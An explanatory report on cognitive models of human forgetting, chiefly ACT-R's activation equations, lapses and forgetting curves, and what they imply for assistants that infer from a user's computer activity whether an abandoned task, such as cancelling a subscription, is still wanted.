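# Bounded memory models of humans for inferring intent from interaction traces

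## What can a record of computer use say about what someone wants?

Software that assists people at a computer often has to infer what they want from what they have done, such as the pages they opened, the forms they half filled in and the messages they sent. The usual methods assume that people choose sensibly, with some error, so their actions are evidence of what they want. But people also forget, and someone who has forgotten what they wanted to do can leave the same record as someone who no longer wants to do it. Bounded memory models describe people whose memory loses, distorts or fails to retrieve some of what they saw, did or intended. Researchers can run such a model in reverse to infer which combination of wants and forgetting best explains the record.

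Suppose a user opens the account page of a streaming service, clicks the button to cancel her subscription and picks a reason from a list. The last page requires her to confirm. Before she does, a colleague phones. They talk for half an hour, and then she shuts the laptop. A week later she has not gone back, and the subscription is still running.

Perhaps she forgot, and still wants to cancel the subscription. Next month's charge will then annoy her. Or perhaps she changed her mind because she remembered a series she had not finished. An assistant that completed the cancellation would then be overruling her. In both cases, the record shows the same clicks on Monday and nothing for the following week.

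The log of her clicks is an *interaction trace*, a time-ordered record of what a person did at a computer, including typing, searches, pages opened and messages sent. A *user model* is a program's representation of a person, used to explain past actions and predict later ones. A *goal* is an outcome that someone is acting to bring about. A *wish* is broader and covers anything the person wants, including a decision not to do something, so keeping the subscription can be a wish just as ending it can. A *lapse* is a failure to act on a wish the person still has, because she did not remember it when she needed to. During a lapse, she has the wish but no corresponding goal. On Wednesday, for example, the user is busy with a spreadsheet, and nothing she does concerns the streaming service.

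A trace doesn't record what a user leaves undone. A week in which she doesn't return to a task is evidence about what she wants only if a user model predicts that she would have returned by now if she still wanted to finish it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the model assumes about her memory.

### Assistants that can press the button

A program that only ranks search results does little harm if it guesses wrong about all this. But since September 2026, two large companies have been selling assistants that act through people's own accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduce dots as "always-on agents" that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. In late October, some dots began to text their users unprompted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported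 on 2 December that OpenAI had extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and that they can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on the access a user grants. OpenAI measures their performance partly on unsubscribing from email lists, a task similar to the one the user left unfinished on Monday.

Meta's rival agent, Muse, also keeps working after its user closes the app. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) says Muse can help lower a bill and promises that it can "act on details that person only mentioned once." This raises the same problem as the subscription. Something a person mentioned once, two months ago, may be something she still wants but has forgotten about, or a passing thought she has since dropped.

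Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before dots act. These checks limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the agent must still guess which of a person's many abandoned forms and half-written messages to bring up.

### Lapses and other ways to fall short

The standard vocabulary for human error comes from two psychologists. Donald Norman, in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and sorted slips by where the failure arises between intention and movement. His slips included some cases of forgetting, such as walking into a room and no longer knowing why. James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), put those cases in a separate class, called lapses. In Reason's scheme, slips are mostly failures of attention and are visible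 to other people, while lapses are mostly failures of memory and often only the person concerned notices them. In a mistake, the person does what she intended, but the plan itself is wrong.

Lapses, in Reason's sense, include skipping a step, losing one's place in a sequence, and forgetting the intention altogether, which is the kind relevant to the subscription. The table lists explanations of the Monday user's behavior in these terms, along with two that involve no error of memory or execution.

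| Explanation | What happened | Does she still want to cancel? | Does she have it in mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | She meant to click "cancel" and hit "pause" beside it | Yes | No, she thinks it is done |
| Mistake | She deleted the app, believing that this stops the billing | Yes | No, she thinks it is done |
| Lapse | The phone call drove the intention out of her mind | Yes | No |
| Weakness of will | She thinks of it every evening and puts it off | Yes | Yes |
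| Change of mind | She decided that the service is worth the money | No | She has settled the matter |

A slip or a mistake usually leaves evidence in the trace, such as a wrong click or a deleted app, but the other three can all result in a week with nothing in the trace.

Some methods for inferring preferences already account for weakness of will. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The paper models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. Offered $100 in thirty days or $110 in thirty-one, she values them at about $3.23 and $3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth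 day comes, she switches and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues then used this model to infer preferences from behaviour. In one test they gave their program a record of a character eating twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. The program, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, even though the character had eaten more often at the doughnut shop. That is only slightly better than even, which is appropriate for three observations. Human judges reasoned in a similar way. In an experiment, 120 people who knew that the character had earlier favoured the café gave their highest rating to temptation as the explanation for a detour into the doughnut shop.

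The Monday user might be like the smoker, intending each night to finish the job but then preferring to sit on the sofa. If so, she doesn't need a reminder, though one may be enough if she has forgotten.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

The method that Evans and colleagues used is *inverse planning*: inferring goals by asking which goals would make the observed actions likely, given a model of how people choose. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning goes the other way, by Bayes' rule:

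P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the program assigns to a goal before observing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result, P(goal | actions), is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions.

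Suppose someone in a maze wants one of three gems, red, blue or yellow, and each is equally likely at the start. She takes a step that a person seeking the red gem would take with probability 0.8, and a person seeking either of the others would take with probability 0.1. The posterior probability that she wants the red gem is then 0.8. A second step with the same probabilities raises it to 0.97.

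The program can only rank the goals and explanations on its list. If the list includes "wants to cancel" and "wants to keep" but not "wants to cancel and has forgotten", the program will never infer the third, however long the trace.

The likelihoods have to come from a theory of how people choose, and the usual one makes them *noisily rational*. It goes by the names of softmax and Boltzmann choice:

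P(action | goal) ∝ exp(α × U(action))

Here U(action) is the utility the person can expect from an action given her goal, counting its later consequences, and α measures how reliably she picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Each extra point of utility an action has multiplies the odds of her choosing it over another action by the same factor, about 2.7 when α is 1 and about 20 when α is 3.

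The rule is popular because it allows for mistakes, so one stray click does not permanently rule out a goal, and because it treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones. It also needs only one number to describe all human imperfection, but that simplicity causes problems.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, show how inference with the noisily rational rule can go wrong. They animated a character in a maze where gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one clip, the character uses a key on the first of two doors on the way to the red gem, without having collected the keys needed to go on, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, people watching knew the character would never reach the red gem, but they were still confident that it was the goal. At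 that moment, a program using the noisily rational rule lowered its probability for the red gem and raised its probability for the yellow gem, because the yellow gem was the only one still reachable without keys. Under that rule, anyone who wanted the red gem would have planned the whole route and saved the key.

Alanqary and colleagues replaced the perfect planner with one that looks only a few steps ahead and added occasional wrong moves. Over 16 clips, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average viewer's, higher than the noisily rational model's. On clips where the character's only mistakes were a few false steps, though, it did slightly worse than models with action noise alone. The analysis included only 18 viewers, and the correlation measures agreement with human guesses about cartoon characters whose errors the researchers had scripted. The result is good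 evidence about how people interpret others, but only indirect evidence that a program would do better at reading a real person's goals.

The subscription example is similar to the red gem example. Someone who wanted to cancel and remembered everything would have gone back by now, so if she hasn't returned after a week, an observer who assumes perfect memory concludes that she wants to keep the subscription.

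The fix that Alanqary and colleagues made does not cover forgotten goals. In a second task, where characters spell words with lettered blocks, their model does allow a goal to change by mistake, so that someone trying to spell "pear" builds "paer". But the goal only changes into a similar one, with a fixed chance at every step, and may change back. It is never forgotten altogether. Their everyday example of bad planning, a person who gets locked out after neglecting to bring the keys, could equally be a memory lapse, since she may have planned to take them and forgotten.

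### Why forgetting is a poor fit for noise

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, and the phone call on Monday could have affected them differently.

*Working memory* holds the few things a person is thinking about, and only for seconds unless she keeps thinking about them. While she was cancelling, it held her place in the process and the next thing to click, and a conversation is enough to push both out.

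*Long-term declarative memory* stores facts and events that a person can put into words. For example, she may remember that she has a subscription, what it costs, and that she began to cancel it on Monday. These memories can last for years, but people can't always retrieve them, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue.

*Prospective memory* is remembering to carry out an intention at a later moment. This is hard because usually nobody asks the person to recall the intention. A cue, such as the time of day or an email from the streaming service, has to bring it back while they are busy with other things. Prospective memory can fail even when declarative memory is intact. The user might go the whole week without thinking about canceling her subscription, yet immediately say she had meant to if a friend asked.

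The chance of a memory lapse varies with circumstances, some of which are visible in a trace. It tends to grow with the time since the person last thought about the matter. It also rises after an interruption, particularly one that leads to other work, and falls when there is a cue. In the textbook chapter *Rationality*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) note that people are more likely to forget a password they do not expect to need again. More generally, they argue that predicting what users will do requires knowing their limits as well as their goals.

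α doesn't account for any of this. With the same options and utilities, the noisily rational rule gives the same chance of an omission a minute after the phone call as six days after it, whether or not a billing email has just arrived. In its usual form, it also treats the errors at each choice as independent. A person who misses the better option one time in ten would then miss it three times in a row only one time in a thousand, so each further evening without a cancellation counts as strong new evidence that she does not want to cancel. But errors from forgetting are not independent. If the intention has not come to mind by Tuesday and nothing happens to revive it, we should expect silence on Wednesday too, and that silence adds little evidence about her wishes.

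Lowering α would help account for forgetting by making omissions of every kind less surprising. But because α applies to everything she does, lowering it would also make her clicks on Monday look more like accidents, and those clicks are the best evidence in the trace that she ever wanted to cancel. Evans and colleagues ran into a similar problem in the doughnut example. A model without temptation could only treat the visit to the café as noise, and its predictions of the character's later choices became vague.

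The observer needs a separate probability of forgetting that varies with delay, interruption and cues but leaves deliberate actions as informative as before. Psychology has candidate models for this, and the most developed may be ACT-R, a computational theory of the mind with equations for when people recall a memory.

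## How does ACT-R explain what people remember and forget?

John Anderson, Christian Lebiere and colleagues developed ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory that can be run as a program, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. To model a task, researchers write down what a person would know at the start, and the program simulates the person step by step. According to the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011), such models can explain how people perform one task and predict how they will perform others.

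ACT-R stores skills and facts separately. Skills are if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to cancel and the page shows a Continue button, click it". Facts, events and intentions are *chunks*, small records in declarative memory. A rule can use a chunk only after the simulated person retrieves it, and retrieval can fail. ACT-R's equations give the chance that retrieval succeeds.

### Activation

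Each chunk has an *activation*, a number that sets how likely and how quickly a person retrieves it. Part of this number comes from the chunk's history. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give this part, the *base-level activation*, as

B = ln(Σ t_j^−d)

Here t_j is the time in seconds since the j-th time the person used or encountered the memory, ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. The sum has one term for each past use. Each use leaves a trace that fades as a power of its age, and at d = 0.5 a trace loses half its strength whenever its age quadruples. B therefore rises with practice and falls with delay, much as the chance of needing a piece of information does in daily life.

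The rest of the activation comes from whatever the person is attending to now, plus chance:

A = B + Σ W_j × S_j + ε

The sum here runs over the cues in front of the person or in her thoughts. W_j is the share of attention that cue j gets, usually 1/n when there are n cues. S_j is the strength of the link from that cue to the memory, and ε is random noise, which changes from one attempt to the next. ACT-R calls the middle term *spreading activation*. A cue linked to many memories helps each of them less:

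S_j = S − ln(fan_j)

The fan of a cue is the number of memories linked to it, and S is a constant, often about 2.

A person retrieves the memory if its activation, noise included, is above a threshold, τ. Averaging over the noise gives the probability of retrieval:

P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − A)/s))

In this formula A leaves out the noise, and s says how large the noise is. A memory exactly at the threshold has an even chance. The time a successful retrieval takes is

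T = F × exp(−A)

where F is a constant that converts activation into seconds. One more unit of activation makes retrieval about 2.7 times faster. Anderson and colleagues report that retrieving a memory at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds across many models.

The Monday user is a minute into the phone call. She decided to cancel an hour ago, then thought of it again when she opened the account page and once more on the last page, so her intention has traces that are 3,600, 300 and 60 seconds old. With d at 0.5, their strengths are about 0.017, 0.058 and 0.129. The logarithm of their sum, 0.204, is −1.59. If the threshold is −1.5, s is 0.5 and nothing around her is a cue, the probability that she retrieves the intention is about 0.45.

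An hour later, if she has not thought about it since, the traces are 7,200, 3,900 and 3,660 seconds old. B has dropped to −3.12 and the probability to 0.04. Most of that loss comes from the two newer traces. The extra hour barely changes the contribution of the trace that was already an hour old, but it reduces the newest trace's contribution from 0.129 to 0.017.

Now suppose she opens the laptop and the cancellation page is still open in a tab. If the tab has her full attention and she links it only with cancelling, the tab adds 2 to the activation.

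| Situation | Activation | Probability of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| One minute into the call, no cue | −1.59 | 0.45 |
| An hour later, no cue | −3.12 | 0.04 |
| An hour later, sees a tab linked only with cancelling | −1.12 | 0.68 |
| An hour later, sees a tab linked with three things | −2.21 | 0.19 |
| An hour later, sees a tab linked with seven things | −3.06 | 0.04 |

If she divides her attention equally between the first of these tabs and a spreadsheet, the tab adds only 1, and the probability is 0.23. How much a cue helps therefore depends on whether it is visible, what else it brings to mind, and what else competes for her attention.

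The evidence for subtracting ln(fan) comes from the *fan effect*, in which people take longer to recognise a fact when they have learned more facts about the same things. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that Peter Pirolli and Anderson published in 1985. People learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practised recognising them for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. Recognition was slowest when both appeared in three, and practice narrowed the gap but did not close it.

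In the ACT-R model of these results, each of the three content words gets a third of the attention, so raising the fan of both person and place from one to three lowers activation by 0.73. This about doubles the predicted retrieval time, and making up the difference takes roughly four times as much practice. The model's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the measured times, with only two constants fitted to the data. This strongly supports the equations as an explanation of how quickly people recognise well-practised sentences, but is weaker support for using them to predict whether someone will remember to cancel a subscription.

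### What makes someone try to remember?

The probability of 0.04 applies to one attempt at retrieval. The equations don't predict when an attempt will happen, which is often the harder question for an intention. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) describes this as a circular problem. She has no reason to try to retrieve the intention unless it is already in mind, in which case she doesn't need to retrieve it.

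Their solution is to have the simulated person pause briefly on each thing she reads and retrieve whatever it brings to mind. They modelled an experiment that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel published in 1990, in which 24 younger and 24 older adults memorised short lists of words. Participants also had to press a key whenever a particular word appeared, which happened in only three of the 42 lists. When the word was familiar, such as "rake", younger adults remembered to press the key 28% of the time and older adults 36%. With an unfamiliar word, such as "sone", the figures were 83% and 94%.

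Trafton and Harrison attribute the difference to fan, the number of memories linked to a cue. In their model, a familiar word has links to 15 other memories and an unfamiliar word has none, so an unfamiliar target brings to mind little besides the instruction. By the same reasoning, the streaming service's home page should be a poor reminder for the Monday user, because she associates it with everything she has watched there. The cancellation page should be a much better reminder, because she has seen it only once.

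### Interrupted goals

Older theories, including earlier versions of ACT-R, modeled goals as a *stack*, in which finishing the newest goal brings back the one before it. If people worked like that, the user would have automatically returned to her cancellation when the phone call ended.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, removed the stack from ACT-R and treated goals as ordinary memories. In their theory, the most active goal directs behaviour, and old goals linger in memory after people finish or abandon them. To direct behaviour, a new goal must become more active than the *interference level*, which is the expected activation of the strongest competing goal. People achieve this by concentrating on the new goal for a second or two. If they concentrated on it for much longer, it would interfere later, when they need to think about something else.

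Altmann and Trafton use a simpler formula for activation, ln(n/√T), where n is how often a person has brought the goal to mind and T is its age in seconds. Suppose the user concentrates on her cancellation for two seconds, bringing it to mind 20 times. Thirty seconds later, its activation is 1.26. If she gave the same two seconds to a goal that came up during the call, and that goal is now ten seconds old, its activation is 1.84, so she acts on it instead. With equal effort, the newer goal always has higher activation unless a random fluctuation or a cue raises the older goal's activation above it.

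This makes cues essential for resuming a task, and Altmann and Trafton add that a cue works only if the person noticed it while she still had the goal in mind. The cancellation page meets that condition but a billing email that arrives on Thursday does not, although the email might still work through older associations between bills and the subscription. The theory matched the timing and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs and repeatedly setting goals aside. Altmann and Trafton also apply it to forgetting the last step of a task.

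*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) tested whether a few seconds' notice of an interruption helps people resume what they were doing. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned tank missions on a computer. The software interrupted them 30 times over three 20-minute sessions, each time making them spend about half a minute sorting objects on a radar-like screen into hostile and neutral. Eight participants got an eight-second warning, during which they could think but not click, and nine got none. Everyone talked aloud throughout.

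The warned participants prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the unwarned participants. Most of their preparation concerned what to do next rather than what they had been doing, and 79% of it referred to something visible on the screen. In the first session, warned participants resumed the task about four seconds faster. In the second and third, the warning made no reliable difference because the unwarned group had become faster at resuming.

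With 17 participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain. A bigger limitation here is that the software returned everyone to the mission after each interruption, so the experiment measured how fast people found their place, not whether they would remember to come back. The Monday user also had some notice, since the phone rang before she answered it, but nothing returned her to the cancellation page after the call.

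A second experiment varied the cue. In *Huh, what was I doing?* (2005), Trafton, Altmann and Brock interrupted 44 students at the same task without warning. When the students returned, some saw a red arrow pointing to the last thing they had clicked, some found the cursor where they had left it, and some got neither. Those with the arrow resumed fastest, and those with the cursor resumed no faster than those with neither. This suggests that an inconspicuous tab in a row of thirty may not work as a cue the way the tab in the worked example did.

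Earlier studies by Mary Czerwinski, Edward Cutrell and Eric Horvitz had found little or no benefit from marking a person's place. Trafton and colleagues reply that those studies measured total task time, which could hide a saving of a few seconds, and used a highlighted cursor as the marker, which people may have treated as a control. Both explanations are reasonable, but the arrow experiment tested neither.

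### Does time do the damage?

The equation for B contains only time, but many psychologists think people forget mainly because other memories interfere. The effects of time and interference are hard to separate outside the laboratory, because more usually happens during a longer delay.

In experiments published in 2006, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi. They varied how long the goal was suspended and how complex the interruption was. People took longer to retrieve their goal after a longer suspension, as decay predicts. They also took longer after a more complex interruption, which the passage of time does not explain.

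Defenders of ACT-R can answer that the theory already includes interference, through the fan of each cue and the competition between goals, and that the decay rate d can summarize several causes. In *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, Stocco, Rice and colleagues (2023) say that ACT-R does not firmly commit to either time or interference as the cause of decay. That protects the theory from the objection, but it also means that a good fit of the equation isn't evidence that memories fade by themselves.

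Whether time or interference causes forgetting affects how an observer of computer use should estimate how much someone has forgotten. If time causes it, the observer only needs to know how long it has been. If interference causes it, the observer should look at what the person did in the meantime, because they would forget less over a quiet day than a busy one. Interaction traces record much of that activity.

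There is also some evidence that interference is easier to measure than decay. *The Interference Gap* (2026) fitted a model with separate terms for interference and decay to data on human memory. Changing the interference term by 20% altered the share of variation the model could predict in new data by three to five percentage points. Changing the decay rates by 20% altered it by less than one point, so quite different decay rates would have fitted the data about equally well. The paper attributes this partly to the spacing of its observations, and data covering days rather than one session might give a more precise estimate of decay.

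Researchers also disagree about whether a forgotten memory has deteriorated or is intact but cannot be retrieved. In *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025) used a 12-minute vocabulary task to estimate how fast each of 33 young adults forgot, then searched brain scans for patterns of resting activity that predicted those rates. They found eight predictive connections between brain networks. None involved the regions they had associated with controlled retrieval, so they concluded that memories deteriorate in storage.

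The connections predicted forgetting speed with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 when the researchers predicted each person's speed using data from the other 32. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because they had picked the eight connections using all 33 people. The conclusion also wouldn't settle the argument about time, since new memories overwriting old ones would count as deterioration too. It does matter for reminders, because a glimpse of the page may restore an intention that is only out of reach, but if the intention has deteriorated, the reminder may have to state what the user meant to do.

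### The shape of forgetting

In ACT-R, traces fade as a power of time. The main alternative is exponential decay, in which a memory loses the same fraction of its strength every hour. The two differ little over short periods but greatly over a week. Suppose the odds of remembering are even after one hour and half that after two. If the odds fall in inverse proportion to time, as they do for a single trace when d and s are both 0.5, they are 1 to 168 after a week. If they keep halving every hour, they are 1 to 2^167, which is effectively zero.

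Averaged data tend to favour the power law. *Between the lines* tested recall up to three days after learning and found that a power function predicted average accuracy better than logarithmic, exponential or linear ones. The result was much less clear for individuals. On average, the power function accounted for 68% of the variation in a person's scores, the exponential for 62% and the linear for 57%, with wide differences between people.

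Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, argue that a forgetting curve need not show how any single memory fades. A memory is recalled only if its strength is above a threshold, so the curve's shape depends on how many memories are near that threshold at each point in time. If memories start with a bell-shaped spread of strengths and each weakens at a constant rate, recall falls slowly at first, then quickly as most of them cross the threshold, then slowly again.

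This argument applies less strongly to ACT-R than to a theory that fits a curve directly to percentages, because ACT-R has its own threshold and calculates activation separately for each memory. But the argument still weakens the case for inferring from a power-shaped average that each memory follows a power law. This matters because an assistant has to judge a single intention on a single Monday, rather than an average.

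The plain equation also fails to predict the *spacing effect*, the well-established finding that people remember something better if they study it twice with a long gap than twice in quick succession. If the test always comes an hour after the second study session, a longer gap between sessions only makes the first trace older. As Stocco and colleagues point out, the equation therefore predicts slightly worse memory.

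In 2005 Philip Pavlik and Anderson repaired this by giving each trace its own decay rate, which depends on how active the memory was when the trace formed:

d_i = c × exp(B_i) + φ

B_i is the base-level activation just before the i-th use, c is a constant, and φ is a trace's decay rate if the memory had no activation. Studying something that is still fresh leaves a trace that fades quickly. With c at 0.25 and φ at 0.3, a gap of ten seconds gives the second trace a decay rate of 0.43, and a gap of 1,000 seconds gives it 0.33. An hour after the second session, activation is −2.15 with the short gap and −1.92 with the long one, so the longer gap now has the advantage. By this account, thinking about cancelling three times within one minute on Monday would do less to keep the intention in memory than thinking about it three times over the day.

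Modellers also correct for spacing to keep their programs stable. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) does so because rehearsal would otherwise raise activation without limit. But the correction fits awkwardly with the two experiments in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, where extra repetitions raised initial memory for sequences of tones without changing how fast people forgot them. The uncorrected equation predicts something close to this, because doubling the repetitions raises the whole curve by a fixed amount. The corrected equation makes memories built from rapid repetition fade faster, though whether the difference would appear in such experiments depends on the schedule and on how researchers score recall.

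### Whose numbers?

*Understanding ACT-R* (2013) argues that no single text defines the theory completely, and that important parts, including the decay rate, change from source to source without explanation. The decay rate, d, is commonly set to the default of 0.5. The 2026 ACT-Up model still uses that default, but it sets noise at 0.25, whereas Anderson and colleagues report about 0.4 as typical. They also acknowledge that the threshold varies substantially from model to model.

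The threshold matters a lot over long delays. With the values in the worked example, the probability that the user retrieves her intention on a given attempt one day later, without a cue, is about 0.002. Lowering the threshold from −1.5 to −5 raises it to about 0.70. If the threshold is −1.5, an observer should expect a week without a cancellation whether or not she still wants to cancel. At −5, she would almost certainly have remembered if she had tried a few times, so a week without a cancellation is good evidence that she has changed her mind.

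One response is to estimate the numbers for each person. Most recent work of this kind focuses on φ, which researchers call the *speed of forgetting*. φ is a memory bound, a number in a user model that represents how forgetful the person is. Among the 33 young adults that Xu and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0.253 to 0.385. By their equations, this difference would make the slowest forgetter about five times as likely as the fastest to retrieve something a week after a single exposure, with probabilities of about 0.03 and 0.006.

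Hake, van der Velde and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* that such estimates can be fairly stable. Each week for up to a year, 51 older people, 24 of them with mild cognitive impairment, took an eight-minute online quiz on pairs such as France and Paris. The software inferred each person's speed of forgetting from right and wrong answers and response times, then converted it into a score, with higher scores for slower forgetting. Scores from different weeks, on topics from pasta to Swahili, had an average correlation of 0.70 across all participants, 0.56 among those with impairment and 0.65 among the healthy.

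The scores also helped distinguish impaired from healthy participants. Given one of each, their average scores would put them in the right order about 87% of the time, which is similar to a standard screening test given by a clinician. The model's close match to each person's average response time is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had fitted two of its constants to that person's response times.

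The score depended on the task, however. In occasional sessions participants had to say the answer instead of choosing from four options, and their scores rose by about 14 points, compared with an average gap of 20 points between the healthy and impaired groups. Participants ranked in roughly the same order on both kinds of test, with a correlation of 0.86. So a quiz may show who forgets faster, but its score may be wrong for a different activity, such as remembering to finish an online form.

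Parameters estimated for a person on one task can sometimes carry over to another. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) examines how readers react when a text mentions something too obvious to need saying, which can lead them to infer that it was unusual. The researchers set each person's parameters from separate reasoning tests, without fitting any to the inferences themselves. This model was better at predicting who would draw the inference than one with the same values for everyone. But sensitivity analyses suggested that persistence, meaning how far a person goes on exploring, was an important influence, so the result provides little evidence on whether a person's speed of forgetting would also carry over.

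In the vocabulary and quiz studies, the researchers also knew what each person was trying to remember, so a wrong or slow answer could only be evidence of weaker memory. An observer of the abandoned cancellation doesn't know whether the user still wants to cancel, and has to infer both that and how fast she forgets from the same week of inactivity.

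## Why would an efficient memory forget, and does it forget what matters less?

If people mainly forgot what they cared least about, a forgotten task would be evidence of what they want. An observer could take the Monday user's week of inactivity as a sign that cancelling never mattered much to her, even if she had forgotten. Whether that inference is sound depends on which memories people keep. John Anderson's *rational analysis* of memory, the theory behind ACT-R's equations, predicts that people keep what they are likely to need. More recent theories add that they keep what is worth the effort.

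### Ranking memories by need

A person knows far too much to search through all of it every time she tries to remember something. Anderson's proposal is that she should start with whatever she is most likely to need at that moment, and stop when

p × G < C

Here p is the probability that she needs the next memory in line, G is what she gains by retrieving a memory she needs, and C is the cost of considering one more. If G is 100 times C, the search should continue until p falls below 1%. She will fail to recall anything further down the list, which is sensible because the average gain from looking there would be less than C. A process that considered many memories at once and gave more resources to the likelier ones would have the same effect.

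The link to activation comes from rewriting p as *need-odds*, p/(1 − p), and applying Bayes' rule to the cues in front of the person. Stocco and colleagues set out the derivation:

ln odds(m given the cues) ≈ ln odds(m) + Σ ln [P(cue_j given m) / P(cue_j)]

The left side is the activation of memory m. The first term on the right is its base-level activation, and the sum is its spreading activation. The derivation assumes that the cues are independent of one another and that any one memory is a tiny part of the whole.

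Suppose the odds that the Monday user needs her intention at an arbitrary moment are 1 to 500, and that the cancellation page is 100 times as likely to be on her screen when she needs the intention as in general. Seeing the page raises the odds to 1 to 5, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the activation. The streaming service's home page, which is on her screen most evenings anyway, adds very little.

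Value enters only through G, which determines when the search stops, so it has no effect on this ranking. Someone may badly need to know where to shut off her water supply, but only once in ten years, so that memory would rank below the name of a colleague she emails every week. On this account, an efficient memory forgets what the person probably won't need, which may include things that matter a great deal to her.

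### Headlines, parents and email

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and the psychologist Lael Schooler tested whether the need for information follows the same patterns as memory. They could not record every demand on people's memories, so they used three records of such demands: two years of *New York Times* headlines, in which each word requires a reader to remember what it refers to; parents' speech to children; and almost five years of Anderson's own email, in which each message called for some memory of the sender. They took stretches of 100 days, or 100 utterances for the speech, and checked which words or senders appeared in the next day or utterance.

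Past frequency predicted future need almost perfectly. A word that had been in the headlines on half of the previous 100 days had about an even chance of appearing the next day. A correspondent who had written to Anderson 20 times in 100 days had about an 18% chance of writing the next day.

Need also fell with time as a power function, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email. On the email curve, the chance of a message from a particular sender was about 25% one day after their last one, 6% after a week and 2% after thirty days. An exponential curve did not fit any of the three records.

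The messages also showed a version of the spacing effect. Among senders who had written exactly twice in 100 days, the odds of another message were lower after a week of silence than after a day. The odds fell by a factor of about seven if the two messages were less than ten days apart, but by only about 2.5 if they were further apart.

Anderson and Robert Milson had already offered an explanation for this, based on a model of library loans. Items differ in how much demand there is for them and in how quickly that demand comes and goes. A burst of use some time ago suggests that an item is no longer in demand. The Monday user's thoughts about cancelling fit this pattern, since they came three times within an hour and then stopped. A memory tuned to these statistics would treat the cancellation as no longer relevant, although the subscription is still running.

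Memory and environment match only in the shape of their curves. In Hermann Ebbinghaus's data on relearning nonsense syllables, retention falls with an exponent of 0.126, far more slowly than need falls in any of the three records. The theory allows for this because it predicts that memory will follow a power function but not which one. Anderson and Schooler accept that the resemblance could be a coincidence, though they think memory has this form because the environment does. The records also cover only demands that come from outside the person, and an intention to cancel a subscription may create no demand that anyone else can see.

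Researchers have since repeated the analysis on much larger collections of tweets and Reddit comments and found results consistent with the earlier ones. But none of the established mathematical models of memory they tried predicted the detailed patterns well. A new model did better, partly because it accounted for an item's range, the span of time over which the item appears. The basic ACT-R equation has no separate term for that span.

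The latest tests try to predict memory performance in advance. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?*, a conference abstract, describes an algorithm that uses Twitter and Reddit statistics to predict how quickly people will recognise items in an experiment. It relies on a *reciprocal square-root law*, under which the best retrieval time for a memory is proportional to 1/√p, where p is how likely the memory is to come up. One way to derive such a law is to assume that the retrieval speeds of all memories add up to a fixed total. The average wait is then shortest when each memory's speed is proportional to √p, so something four times as likely to come up should take half as long to retrieve.

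*Environmental patterns predict memory performance*, Omnicuris' summary for clinicians of a February 2026 paper by Anderson and colleagues, reports that how fluently people recognised words correlated highly with how probable those words were in the environment. The paper's algorithm also predicted results from other kinds of experiment. These results are stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves. Recognising a word is easier than remembering an intention, though, because the word on the screen is its own cue.

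### Memory on a budget

Anderson's stopping rule includes a penalty for searching. *Resource-rational* models extend the idea by including penalties for thinking in the quantity that a person maximises, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes. Researchers have built such models of what people store, what they keep in mind and how long they search.

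Models of storage often treat memory as *lossy compression*, like a photograph saved at lower quality to take up less space. The aim is to minimise

expected error + λ × bits stored

where λ is the price of storing one bit. Remembering which day of the month the subscription renews takes about five bits, because there are up to 31 possibilities. Remembering only whether it is early, in the middle or late in the month takes about 1.6. The exact day is worth storing only if the extra precision prevents errors that would cost more than 3.4λ. Christopher Bates and Robert Jacobs have modelled visual memory along these lines, and David Nagy and Gergő Orbán have applied the same idea to memories of events, where people keep the gist and fill in the rest from general knowledge.

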